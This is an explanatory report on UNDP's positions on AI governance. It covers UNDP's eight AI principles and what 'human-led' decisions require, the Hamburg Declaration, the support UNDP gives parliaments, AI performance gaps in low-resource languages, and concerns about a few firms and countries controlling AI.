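# UNDP's positions on AI governance, human rights and responsible AI in development

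## What is UNDP, and what does it ask of AI in the name of human rights?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is the UN agency that supports development in poorer countries. It advises governments, helps them write policies and runs projects with them, in areas including elections and flood defences. UNDP (2026) told its Executive Board, the group of member states that oversees it, that it was present in 170 countries and territories and had delivered $19.6 billion of work over the previous four years.

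UNDP's guiding idea is human development, which means widening people's freedom and ability to live lives they value, not only raising their incomes. If two countries have the same income per head, but girls finish school in one and leave at eleven in the other, the first is more developed on this view. UNDP has published a Human Development Report since 1990. An editorially independent office writes it and ranks countries by a Human Development Index. *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*, from the think tank International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes the index as a summary of average achievement in health, education and standard of living. The 2025 edition of the report is about AI.

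A foundation model is a large, general AI model on which developers build many applications. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips and data centres. Models learn from digital text and speech, so they tend to work badly in low-resource languages, which have little of either. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test frontier AI for severe risks; Britain now calls its own the AI Security Institute. UNDP instead takes a rights-based approach, judging a policy or system by whether it respects people's human rights and lets them hold someone to account.

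### Which texts are policy

UNDP has put its name to many statements about AI that commit it to different degrees. They rank roughly as follows.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Plan 2026–2029 | UNDP and its Executive Board | UNDP as an organisation |
| AI Policy | UNDP | UNDP's own work |
| Hamburg Declaration (2025) | UNDP and 57 other endorsers | Each endorser, voluntarily |
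| Guidance notes and reports | UNDP | Nobody: they are advice |
| Human Development Report 2025 | An independent office within UNDP | Nobody |
| Essays and speeches | UNDP or the official concerned | Nobody |

The Strategic Plan comes first because member states took part in it. The UNDP/UNFPA/UNOPS Executive Board (2026) lists it among its 2025 decisions as 2025/23, and UNDP files it in its public rulebook under "Regulations and Rules", with effect from 1 January 2026. In the plan, UNDP (2025) names digital and AI transformation as one of three "accelerators" of its work, alongside gender equality and sustainable finance, and bases all its objectives on a commitment to human rights. These commitments are broad, so a project manager who wants to know whether a chatbot may screen applications for cash grants has to consult the AI Policy.

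For that policy, UNDP's AI website gives eight principles, each one sentence long, with no date, detailed scope or procedure for breaches. The index of UNDP's online rulebook listed no AI policy in January 2026, and the changes UNDP posted there between July and November do not include one. UNDP may have added the policy in the months between, or may keep it on an internal site. If it is internal, an outsider who thinks a project has broken it can cite only the eight sentences on the website.

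The Human Development Report, at the lower end of the ranking, needs particular care because journalists and governments often quote it as UNDP's view. The 2025 edition argues that AI's effects depend on the choices people make about it, but carries a notice that its findings do not represent UNDP's official position.

### The eight principles

The first principle, "Do No Harm", is that AI systems should not cause or worsen harm, including social, cultural, environmental and political harm as well as harm to human rights. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every system, since any system that sorts welfare claims, for example, will get some of them wrong. The published sentence doesn't specify how much error is tolerable, or whether to compare a system with perfection or with the clerk it replaces, so whoever applies the principle has to decide both.

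The second (purpose, necessity and proportionality) requires whoever wants to use AI to justify doing so and to have "clear and legitimate aims". Reading satellite images to find flooded houses would pass easily. Scanning refugees' private messages for signs of fraud probably would not, because the intrusion is out of proportion to the legitimate aim of preventing fraud.

The third principle, on human control of decisions, is discussed at length below. Under the fourth, on fairness, AI systems shall not entrench or reproduce bias, discrimination or exclusion. The word "reproduce" covers a lending model that has merely learned from decades of loans to men. UNDP does not specify a measure of fairness, and the measures can conflict. When groups differ in their repayment records, a lender generally cannot equalise both approval rates and error rates between them.

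The fifth, privacy, commits UNDP to safeguarding personal data, with particular attention to vulnerable populations. The sixth requires enough transparency for users to understand a model and trace what it did. The seventh, safety, requires people to design, maintain and use AI systems so that they withstand misuse and failure. The eighth, sustainability, is the mildest because it calls for considering environmental and long-term social effects in proportion to the risk but sets no limit on either.

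Most of the principles use "shall" or "will", which express obligation, but the first and last use "should", which in rule-drafting usually marks a recommendation. A lawyer defending a project would notice the difference. Still, a website summary may not reflect careful drafting, and it would be odd if UNDP meant the ban on harm to be weaker than the rule on explainability.

Little in the list is unique to UNDP. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out ten principles for the whole UN system, covers most of the same points and draws on a recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Shared principles help agencies that run projects together. The wording is general because dozens of organisations with very different work had to be able to accept it.

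### What "human-led" requires

The third principle bears most directly on human rights. Under it, decisions "shall remain human-led" if they involve ethical judgment, human rights, legal obligations, access to services, the allocation of resources or any other "rights-affecting outcomes". That covers most of what a welfare office, a court or a relief agency does. UNDP's sentence does not define "human-led", which can be read in two ways.

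A caseworker might receive a list from a model each morning, with a score and a recommendation for every applicant for a cash grant, and click "approve" on all of them. Under the reading that best fits the principle's wording, the model has led and the caseworker has followed, because "led" means more than "approved" and the principle's heading puts human autonomy next to oversight and accountability. A looser reading would say the caseworker leads, since nothing takes effect without the click and a named person can be blamed, but a signature can provide some accountability without any autonomy.

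Under the more demanding reading, the official would need the authority to overrule the model, enough time and information to form a view of each case, and no penalty for disagreeing. An agency could test for this by counting how often officials overrule the model or, better, by including cases with known errors and checking who catches them. The published principle doesn't require these conditions or tests.

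Having officials merely approve AI outputs looks like a poor safeguard, given how UNDP itself describes government offices. *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026), UNDP's essay on how countries are adopting AI, describes officials who have the power to decide but lack the concepts, critical eye and practical experience to govern AI or use it responsibly. Such officials can approve an output but can hardly lead the decision. The essay also lists possible harms, such as a delayed welfare payment or a misread identity, and calls for people to be able to challenge or correct the outcome. The eight principles, as published, include no such right. The transparency principle calls for an explanation to "the end-user of the AI model", who in the cash-grant office is the caseworker rather than the applicant with the low score.

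Requiring an official to judge every file afresh may be too demanding. AI would then save little time, and an agency with a shrinking budget might help fewer people. Human clerks also make mistakes and discriminate. A sensible compromise would be to review the model's approvals lightly and reserve full human judgment for refusals, where a mistake harms the applicant most. UNDP's wording doesn't allow for this distinction because it covers all decisions on access to services.

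UNDP will soon face the question internally. According to UNDP's *Annual report of the Office of Audit and Investigations* (2026), the investigators who handle staff misconduct set up a unit for AI, data science and financial forensics in 2025 and planned to start rolling out its tools in 2026. They expect AI to help them find fraud triggers, watch for statistical outliers and detect "potential proxies for sexual misconduct". Such a flag can start an inquiry that ends someone's contract, so the third principle very likely covers it. The investigators say they have put governance and security frameworks in place for the tools, but they do not describe these frameworks or mention the AI Policy.

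### The Hamburg Declaration

The AI Policy covers UNDP's own conduct. UNDP sought similar promises from others through the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (the targets UN members set themselves for 2030). UNDP and Germany's development ministry, BMZ, proposed a set of principles in 2024, consulted on them for a year and launched the result at a conference in Hamburg on 2 June 2025. BMZ calls the declaration the first global one specifically on AI in international development (*Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI*, 2025).

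The promises are voluntary and come under five headings, which IISD summarises. Under "people", signatories promise to promote AI that respects human rights, to let people take part on equal terms and to protect them from harm. Under "planet", they promise greener computing and openness about AI's environmental impact, and under "prosperity", they promise infrastructure, skills and support for local innovation. "Peace" covers the integrity of information and safe digital spaces. Under "partnerships", they promise to share knowledge and to treat AI as a digital public good, which roughly means open technology that anyone may use.

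More than 40 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and research bodies initially endorsed the declaration alongside UNDP and BMZ. BMZ's *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026) lists 58 names as of June 2026. Eight are national ministries, from Austria, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia. The declaration aims to empower developing countries, but Brazil is the only one represented by a ministry. The East African Community and the Smart Africa alliance have also signed. The companies include Tata Consultancy Services and the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, but none of the American or Chinese companies that build frontier models.

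The same document, an "implementation snapshot", is the nearest thing to evidence of what the Declaration has done. It mostly counts activities:

- FAIR Forward, a programme that BMZ pays for, trained more than 256,000 people in Africa and Asia.
- The East African Community trained 320 policymakers in eight countries.
- UNDP's Trust and Safety Reimagined Lab brought together 17 teams to design tools against AI harms.
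- KfW, the German state development bank, built a Digital Rights Check into its digital projects to identify risks to privacy, non-discrimination and free expression.

These are outputs, meaning things that organisations did or produced. The snapshot has no figures that would show whether rights are better protected, such as the number of people who won back a benefit that a system had wrongly refused, the change in error rates for the groups that had suffered most, or the number of systems an agency withdrew after a check like KfW's. A count of people trained does not show whether any of them later stopped a bad system. The snapshot also gives no starting date for the 256,000, so readers cannot tell how many of them would have had the training without the Declaration.

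BMZ openly states that the results come from voluntary self-reports by 13 endorsers, fewer than a quarter of the total. Endorsers also told the organisers that putting principles such as accountability and human rights into practice was still a challenge. The snapshot's broader statement that the Declaration is "delivering results" is fair if "results" means activity, but premature as a claim about rights.

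### Whom UNDP can bind

UNDP has ways to enforce rules on itself. In 2025, its audit office issued 99 reports with 229 recommendations, and its investigators closed 133 investigations, 57 of which found evidence of misconduct. UNDP ended several contracts as a result and barred 16 vendors. People outside the organisation can complain to its Social and Environmental Compliance Unit, which that year completed an inquiry into UNDP Colombia's partnership with an oil and gas company. A community harmed by an AI project could presumably complain to the unit too.

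UNDP's existing rules and audits give force to some of the eight principles. The rulebook has separate policies on data protection and information security, and the auditors examined data privacy and cybersecurity in 2025. None of the 11 corporate audits that year was about AI. UNDP updated its rules on staff misconduct in February 2026, but its summary of the changes does not mention AI, and it is far from clear that using an unexplainable model would count as misconduct. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, distinguishes more openly between principles and rules. GCF (2026) presents the fund's AI principles as a working guide until a formal instruction sets out binding obligations for staff.

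Even a binding rule would be hard to police. Employees are likely to experiment with AI tools whether or not their institution supports them, according to Khuloud Odeh, chief information officer of the UN's telecommunications agency (Smith, 2026, *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*). In October 2026 UNDP introduced a procedure requiring staff to get a documented, risk-based waiver to temporarily use online services outside its approved list. This is a general security measure, but it probably covers a good deal of casual AI use.

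UNDP has much less power over everyone else. It cannot order a ministry to follow the eight principles, let alone OpenAI or Google, but it can set conditions in its contracts. In November 2026 UNDP rewrote its standard conditions for construction work, adding clauses on social and environmental standards, child labour and trafficking, and expanding its rights to audit and investigate. Builders have to accept these conditions to get the work. UNDP could make its AI principles binding on software suppliers in the same way, by writing them into contracts. This would work on firms that need UNDP's business, but the largest AI developers do not need it.

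The case for voluntary rules rests mainly on speed and influence. A treaty can take many years, and governments that dislike it don't join, whereas the Hamburg declaration went from initial principles to a signed text in one year. UNDP also advises countries while they are still deciding their approach, and its website lists 21 national AI assessments and nine national AI strategies. A small ministry drafting its first strategy is likely to start from the text its adviser provides. Local campaigners can also quote a public promise back to the government that made it.

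Critics of such promises reply that there is no penalty for breaking them. The organisations that sign tend to be those already inclined to behave well, and a government can use its signature as a reason to delay a law. The Hamburg record does little to answer these criticisms, because its results are self-reported, there is no independent check, and the most powerful companies are absent. Voluntary texts seem useful mainly as drafts of binding contract terms or statutes. There are early signs of movement in that direction, such as the national AI strategy and guidelines that Mauritius launched with UNDP's technical help, but citizens cannot enforce a strategy in court as they could a law.

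### Passing the task to parliaments

UNDP looks to national parliaments to help govern AI because their elected members have the mandate to legislate and hold governments to account. It expects their response to partly determine whether AI serves the public interest or deepens inequality. Its guidance note *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 October 2026, covers parliaments' main concerns, the steps they have begun to take and the support they need.

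UNDP, the Malaysian parliament and two international associations of parliaments laid the groundwork at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. UNDP's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* (2026) reports that over 200 parliamentarians and experts from around 70 countries attended. The conference programme, *Lawmaking and oversight*, states that parliaments can turn ethical and human-rights principles into binding obligations, and it lists four ways to do so. A risk-based law imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses. A rights-based law starts from what a person is owed, such as an explanation or an appeal. Sectoral rules leave AI in hospitals to the health regulator and AI in banks to the financial regulator, and liability rules settle who pays when something goes wrong. The organisers recommend combining these approaches and phasing in reforms, which suits a parliament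 that cannot write a complete AI law in one session.

A rights-based statute could fill gaps in the eight principles. It could entitle the applicant with the low score to a reason for the decision and a hearing before an official with the power to reverse it. It could also specify whether a click counts as human leadership.

The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), one of the organisers of the Kuala Lumpur meeting, reports that the members' declaration called for global red lines on AI, so that power would not rest solely with technology companies. CPA says the members were deeply concerned about the lack of safeguards. According to BGIPU, the British group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the declaration also advises national parliaments to assess their own readiness for AI, set common rules, look into bias and check existing laws on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity for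 weak points. Checking existing laws may be the most useful step for a poor country, because amending a data law is quicker than starting from nothing. In *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments*, UNDP proposes to support parliaments by tracking AI's effects, helping members and committees to specialise, and supporting public hearings.

The plan depends on parliaments that can stand up to the executive, and many cannot. UNDP is awkwardly placed to strengthen them because it works with the governments they are supposed to scrutinise, and in 2025 it drew a quarter of its resources from governments in the countries it serves. The plan's reach is also limited. UNDP acknowledges in *Seeing Around the Bend* that many countries will rely on systems designed and governed elsewhere. A law passed in Malawi can determine what the country's welfare ministry may buy and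 how it must handle appeals, but it gives Malawi far less control over the foreign company that trained the model.

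## Why does UNDP want AI built for local languages and local conditions?

A foreign company's model may also work badly in Chichewa, which most Malawians speak. UNDP treats this as a development problem because a farmer or patient who cannot use a tool gets nothing from it. The same reasoning applies to other local conditions. UNDP (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that it had introduced software in Turkmenistan that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and can run offline. A more powerful model that needed a steady internet connection would be less useful in a remote clinic. Countries also have different priorities. Masango and Chan (2026) write in *Global commitments, local action*, an essay from UNDP and the UN's Internet Governance Forum, that some countries are developing advanced AI, while others worry more about affordable connections or content in their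 own languages.

### How a language ends up with worse AI

The problem starts with training data, most of which developers take from the web. Low-resource languages such as Twi, Sinhala and Quechua appear on less than 0.1 percent of websites, according to *Every Language Matters*, a UNDP essay (Klatte, Hradecky and colleagues, 2024). Such languages can still have many speakers, and some 18 million people speak Twi. *State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two official national languages. One, with 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other, with 18 million, had 5,500.

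A model trained on little data in a language makes more mistakes in it, and developers are less likely to notice them. To find the mistakes, developers need test sets, which are collections of questions or sentences with known right answers, and fluent speakers have to write or check these. Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages by how much raw text and how much labelled data (text in which people have marked the right answers) each one had. They put 88% of the languages in the lowest class, which has almost none of either. Developers can machine-translate English material instead, but civil society groups warn that this introduces new errors, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity*.

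Undetected errors reach users. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), staff of UNDP and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, write in their essay *Building Safer AI for All Languages* that a model asked a question in a low-resource language often relies on the few documents it has in that language, and generally falls back on English sources if it has none. The answer may then be fluent but have little substance, or it may describe another country's crops and laws.

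Users also pay more for these answers. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and systems designed around English tend to cut other languages into more fragments. Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues found in *ChatGPT MT* (2023) that ChatGPT needed several tokens for each character of Ol Chiki, the script of the Santali language. Song and colleagues put the extra cost at up to five times the English price. Translating the question into English first doesn't fully close the performance gap, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*.

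People who get poor answers at a high price have little reason to come back, and those who can will switch to English or French. Developers then see few customers and receive little new data, so they build the next model from much the same data. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on AI in Bengali, describes the same loop working in a language's favor, with more data producing better models, which attract more users and investment. Bengali is one of the world's most widely spoken languages, but AI in Bengali still lags in technical uses such as understanding computer code.

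### How large is the gap?

Robinson and colleagues tested translation from English into 203 languages, using 1,012 sentences for each. They scored each system by how closely its output matched a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. NLLB, in the last column, is an open-source model built specifically for translation.

| Language | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | Google Translate | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
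| French | 71.3 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 69.7 |
| Tamil | 34.5 | 42.7 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Hausa | 22.4 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Igbo | 16.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 41.4 |
| Swati | 6.7 | 24.1 | no score | 43.3 |

Spelling and word length affect the scores, so comparing systems within a language is safer than comparing languages. All four systems did about equally well in French, but GPT-4 trailed NLLB by 13 points in Hausa and 19 in Swati. The number of Wikipedia pages in a language was by far the best predictor of how ChatGPT compared with NLLB, which fits the explanation above about scarce data.

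Both GPT models are long out of date, so these scores do not measure today's gap, but more recent evidence indicates that a gap remains. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its first report in July 2026. In it, the panel wrote that most languages "are either excluded or have much lower performance", according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*.

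The panel returned to the subject in November 2026 with a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI, which the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) summarises. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and found that safety protections can be weaker in some low-resource languages. The panel notes that countries can use test sets developed with native speakers to see how a system performs for their own people, though it recommends no single remedy. A health ministry deciding how far to trust a chatbot in Hausa would do better to commission such a test than to rely on a global average.

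### Where the 1.2 billion comes from

UNDP often says that AI is missing or works badly for the 1.2 billion native speakers of low-resource languages. Klatte and colleagues used the figure in October 2024 without citing a source, and UNDP repeated it in *AI Action Summit Side Event* (2025), a notice for a meeting in Paris.

Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, does cite a source for the figure in *AI for Development*. UNDP first published the issue containing the essay, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 10 April 2025, though the essay's web page carries images from October 2026. Opp's footnote names a paper on estimating the quality of machine translations, but the link beside it leads to the paper by Robinson and colleagues, whose main text does not contain the figure. The named paper's subject also makes it an unlikely source for a count of the world's speakers.

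The figure of over 1.2 billion may still be roughly right if "low-resource" is defined narrowly. Joshi and colleagues counted about 1.0 billion speakers in their lowest class of languages and 2.3 billion in the lowest three. On a broad definition, the figure is much too low. An earlier UNDP article on Kazakhstan, *No language left behind*, counts Hindi as low-resource, and Hindi alone has over 500 million speakers. Song and colleagues apply "over 1.2 billion" to everyone who speaks something other than the typical high-resource languages, which would be several billion people by Joshi and colleagues' count. Many of those people also speak a language that AI handles well, so none of these totals measures how many people AI shuts out. UNDP should either define the group or drop the number, since its case does not depend on it.

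### How an average can hide the harm

Take an invented example. A benefits system screens 100,000 people, all of whom are eligible, and wrongly rejects some of them.

| Group | People | Error rate | Wrongly rejected | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language speakers | 80,000 | 2% | 1,600 | 44% |
| Minority-language speakers | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 56% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 3.6% | 3,600 | 100% |

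The ministry could truthfully announce that the system is right more than 96% of the time, even though a fifth of the people suffer 56% of the errors. A spot check might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 100 files would contain only about four wrong rejections, two of them from the minority. Appeals would help only if people who struggle with the official language managed to file them.

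UNDP's fairness principle, under which AI shall not reproduce exclusion, would cover this system, but the ministry won't know it has a problem unless it counts errors by language. Those counts would also show where to spend money. Halving the minority's error rate would spare 1,000 people a wrongful rejection, compared with 800 for the majority.

### What UNDP does about it

UNDP's main language programme is the Local Language Accelerator. By November 2025 UNDP had launched it in nine countries: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana, Lesotho, Mexico, Namibia, Peru, the Republic of Congo and Serbia. Local teams collect and digitize text or speech, agree on rules for its use and help build public-interest applications. UNDP also advises governments, and says it contributed to the language sections of Serbia's and Ghana's national AI strategies. UNDP now says it has supported ten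 countries with digitization.

The accelerator's most distinctive feature is its approach to ownership. Opp describes "locally beneficial licensing models", and Song and colleagues report that local language communities and other "key stakeholders" decide who owns the data and how to share the revenue. UNDP tested partnership models in a three-month pilot with 70 innovators from 17 countries. *Harnessing Multilingual AI for Industrial Development Growth and Powering Local Communities* (2025), UNDP's account of the lessons, recommends licences that communities control. These descriptions do not give the terms of any actual licence, such as what a foreign company would have to pay.

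One project is *Lorya*, a tool that turns scanned books, newspapers and manuscripts into clean text for training AI models. Ordinary scanning software often fails on old typefaces and mixed scripts. UNDP is building on a solution for Serbian and hopes that teams elsewhere can adapt it at low cost. France funds the project, which runs from January 2025 to December 2026. The project page lists contributions of $202,722 and spending of about $155,000, but no results. The obvious results to publish would be how many pages the tool has converted, how accurately, and whether any Serbian model has improved as a result.

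UNDP also conducts national AI Landscape Assessments, which review a country's infrastructure, skills, laws and ethical safeguards so that the government can base its AI strategy on evidence. UNDP's website lists 21 of these assessments, up from 10 in November 2025.

The AI Trust and Safety Re-imagination Programme, which UNDP launched in early 2025, looks for safeguards suited to local harms. It assumes that developers need to build protections into their models but cannot anticipate everything that goes wrong in a particular place. Practitioners in 60 countries answered UNDP's call for proposals, and UNDP chose the 17 teams that the Hamburg snapshot mentions. Among them, Migrasia has a chatbot for migrant workers in Hong Kong, who may rely on machine translation to understand legal or employment matters, and Silverguard, in Brazil, works on detecting fraud. *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination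 Programme* reports that 26% of submissions concerned misinformation, 23% gaps in governance and 14% low-resource languages. These shares reflect what applicants chose to work on, so they are weak evidence of how common each harm is. Until UNDP publishes its promised report on what the teams achieved, the programme is best judged as a way of finding ideas.

### Will general models close the gap anyway?

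A finance minister might reasonably ask why a poor country should pay for AI built for local languages and conditions when each new model handles more languages than the last. GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT by 18 points in Hausa and by less than one in French, so the weaker language gained far more from general progress. Companies are also adding languages on their own initiative. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that the company had used AI to add over 110 languages to Google Translate in a year, for a total of 249 (reported in *Mind your language*, a UNDP feature). Half a billion people speak the added languages, and no UNDP project comes close to that scale.

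But general models can't improve in a language without digitized text and speech, and hardly any exists for the languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class. Someone has to scan a printed newspaper archive, for example, before a model can learn from it. Adding a language to a menu also doesn't guarantee good translations, and nobody can tell whether the gap has closed without a test set.

Specialised models can also be cheaper. In 2023, Robinson and colleagues estimated that translating their whole test into one language cost about 9 cents with NLLB and $26 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 translated worse in most of the languages they compared. Prices have changed since then. The UN panel also sees more than one way to build AI capacity and cites documented benefits from task-specific applications in health and agriculture.

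The objection is therefore a good reason for a small country, which is probably short of compute anyway, not to train its own rival to the big general models. But digitization and test sets are still worthwhile, because they remain useful whichever company's model people end up using.

### Who gains when a language goes digital?

Digitizing a language can also hurt the people who speak it. Good speech recognition can let police transcribe phone calls in a minority language that they could not transcribe before. Song and colleagues list automated monitoring for cybercrime among the benefits of multilingual AI, and a government could use similar tools against dissidents. To address such harms, UNDP relies on consent, records of where data came from, and shared benefit. Consent protects the person who records sentences for a dataset, but the finished tool can be used on everyone who speaks the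 language, including those who refused to take part. Local control does not remove this risk either if the "key stakeholders" include the ministry that speakers fear.

The money made from local language data may also go elsewhere. Nii Longdon Sowah, a computer engineering lecturer at the University of Ghana and one of Klatte's co-authors, says that most language data comes from foreign-funded projects and rarely becomes available to the local community. Open licences solve that problem, but they also let outside companies use the data without owing anything to the people who provided it. Mozilla Common Voice, for example, collects recordings from volunteers in more than 130 language communities and lets anyone use them for free, whether a start-up in Accra or a large American company.

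A licence that charges outsiders could bring some revenue back, but it would give developers a reason to leave the language out of the general models that most people use. It is also in tension with the Hamburg Declaration's promise to treat AI as a digital public good. A sensible compromise would be free use for researchers, public bodies and small local firms, with a fee for large companies. The fee would be difficult to enforce, because a community can rarely see what a company trained its model on and may not be able to afford a lawsuit abroad.

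## Why does UNDP worry that a few countries and firms control AI?

A handful of companies, most of them American, sell the chips, own the data centres and train the models that everyone else uses, so a small country has to accept AI largely on their terms. Two reports set out UNDP's worry about this. The 2025 Human Development Report, whose findings are not UNDP's official position, looks at the power some people gain over others through AI. *The Next Great Divergence*, which UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau released in December 2025, looks at what may happen to countries that start behind.

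### AI as a matter of choice

In its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, UNDP argues that trying to predict AI's effects is self-defeating because they depend on human choices. UNDP instead asks which choices in designing, buying and using AI would make it work for people.

The report's main answer is that AI should complement workers. It uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's term "so-so technology" for machines that replace workers without making the economy much more productive. If a bank replaces its phone staff with a chatbot that customers hate, the bank saves some wages, but hardly anyone else gains. If a nurse in a clinic with no doctor uses AI to help with diagnoses, patients get care they would otherwise have to travel for. The report recommends that governments encourage uses that complement workers through labour rules, training and research incentives, and that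 developers test how far their models advance human development as well as how well they perform.

The report draws on a survey in 21 countries about how people expect AI to affect their work. In the less developed countries, 70% expected AI to make them more productive, and 57% expected it to replace or significantly change their current job. Both shares are inflated because they include half of those who answered "neutral", and expectations are a poor guide to outcomes. The report also sorts existing jobs by their exposure to AI. The largest group falls into "a big unknown", where AI could either replace workers or help them. This leaves room to choose how AI is used in those jobs, but it doesn't show who would make that choice.

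### Who has power over whom?

In chapter 5, the report defines "power over" people as being able to affect their prospects, change their options or influence what they believe and want. The stakes are higher when a few people hold such power over many, when it affects someone's property, freedom or life, and when it extends to many parts of life. On this view, good results are not enough, because people also care who made a decision and whether they can contest it.

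Much of the chapter covers the algorithms that choose what social media users see. The rest covers who supplies AI, using market share figures from research by Gambacorta and Shreeti.

| Part of the market | Measure | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Revenue from graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, 2023 | Nvidia 92%, AMD 3% |
| Cloud computing | Revenue, first quarter of 2024 | Amazon 31%, Microsoft 25%, Google 11% |
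| AI applications | Monthly visits | ChatGPT 87% |
| Funding of AI firms | Capital raised, 2023 | Large technology companies 33% |

Nvidia dominates its market far more than any cloud company dominates its own. But its 92% share is measured by revenue and excludes other kinds of AI chip, including some that cloud companies design for themselves. Further up the supply chain, one company, ASML, effectively controls the equipment for making advanced chips. The figures are two to three years old, and this industry changes quickly.

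The report finds much more competition among foundation models, with dozens of labs developing them and several models openly available. A university in Accra can download and adapt an open one, although it still needs chips to run it. The report warns that this market could quickly become concentrated if one model got far ahead of the others.

AI is also concentrated geographically. The United States hosted about half of the world's data centres in March 2024 and received some $70 billion of the $97 billion in notable AI investment that year. For countries that rely on foreign technology, the dangers include lock-in and shared failures. A ministry that builds its benefits system on one company's cloud may find it too expensive to leave when the price goes up, and an outage abroad can stop its payments.

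### Grigera's objection

Juan Grigera, who studies technological change at King's College London, accepts much of this but thinks the word "choice" hides the problem. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his article in the journal *Development and Change*. Grigera credits the report with rejecting the idea that technology arrives by itself and remakes society regardless of what people want. But he objects that it describes these decisions as if humanity were making them together. A worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a civilian in a war where AI picks the targets, has no part in the choice.

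Grigera supports this with a count of the report's language. AI appears about ten times a page and is the grammatical subject about twice a page, while the firms behind it are mentioned only in passing, if at all. The foreword supports his point, since it opens with AI "racing ahead at lightning speed" before insisting that people decide. But such a count measures style better than substance, and the complaint about firms is unfair to chapter 5, which names Nvidia and ASML and charts the market shares that Grigera himself uses. He adds that the United States and China account for 88% of relevant foundation models, and that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014.

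Grigera's criticism of "augmentation", a word the report uses well over a hundred times, is more damaging. The term covers both workers who gain discretion from AI and workers who lose it. An architect who tests designs with AI gains discretion, while a council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves a model's replies loses it, as does the caseworker who clicks "approve" on a list of cash grants. Grigera also doubts the report's showcase example, radiology, where demand for staff has held up despite AI. He attributes this to caps on training and staff shortages. AI cannot bring cancer screening to a poor country that lacks scanners and people to run them.

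UNDP's own texts contain a partial answer. UNDP's 2025 report calls for policies that limit AI's "curbs on worker agency", a standard the council officer's new job would not meet. It also says that most people have little direct say over algorithms. UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* describes this agency as working through institutions, incentives and investment choices. A parliament could therefore still give the dismissed worker a right of appeal, even though the worker had no choice in what happened. In *Seeing Around the Bend*, UNDP adds that a country can have agency without making all its own technology. The practical goal is enough skill at home to make real choices, such as turning down a bad contract.

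This is a reasonable defence of "choice" as an idea, but it doesn't answer Grigera's demand to know who would have to give something up. The chapter on power mainly recommends international cooperation and audits, and suggests that competition policy may not be able to deal with concentration in AI. It doesn't name a company that should lose any particular power or say who should take it away.

### The forecast of a new divergence

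UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an essay on the report of the same name, applies the same concern to countries. It begins in 1800, when most countries were poor and incomes differed little between regions. By 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. Many poorer countries have caught up somewhat in the last half-century, and UNDP fears that AI will reverse that progress.

Richer countries have the electricity, internet connections, skills and computing power to benefit from AI, an advantage UNDP calls the capability gap. Poorer countries also have less protection when AI does damage, which UNDP calls the vulnerability gap. People in Asia and the Pacific start from very unequal positions. Incomes in Singapore are nearly 200 times those in Afghanistan, about a quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation.

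Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for the region, traces both gaps through three areas:

- **People's capabilities.** Wealthy countries use AI to improve health and skills quickly. Where official registers miss the poorest people, automated welfare may shut them out.
- **Economic performance.** Rich countries can pay to retrain workers. The Philippines and Viet Nam may lose jobs without having the budget to do so.
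- **Governance.** Weak regulators come to rely on foreign systems they cannot audit, and the dependence lasts.

UNDP publicises the report with many numbers of different kinds. The numbers below come from UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, the report's web page, the essay, and the UNDP press release *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025).

| Figure | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1.2 billion AI users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries | Measurement of use |
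| Two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, close to 5% in many low-income countries | Measurement of use |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs down about 5% | Measurement |
| About 2 percentage points more GDP growth a year in Asia-Pacific | Projection |
| Productivity up by as much as 5% in sectors such as finance and health | Projection |
| Nearly $1 trillion of extra GDP in South-East Asia over a decade | Projection |
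| More than 40% of AI-related data breaches due to misuse of generative AI by 2027 | Projection |

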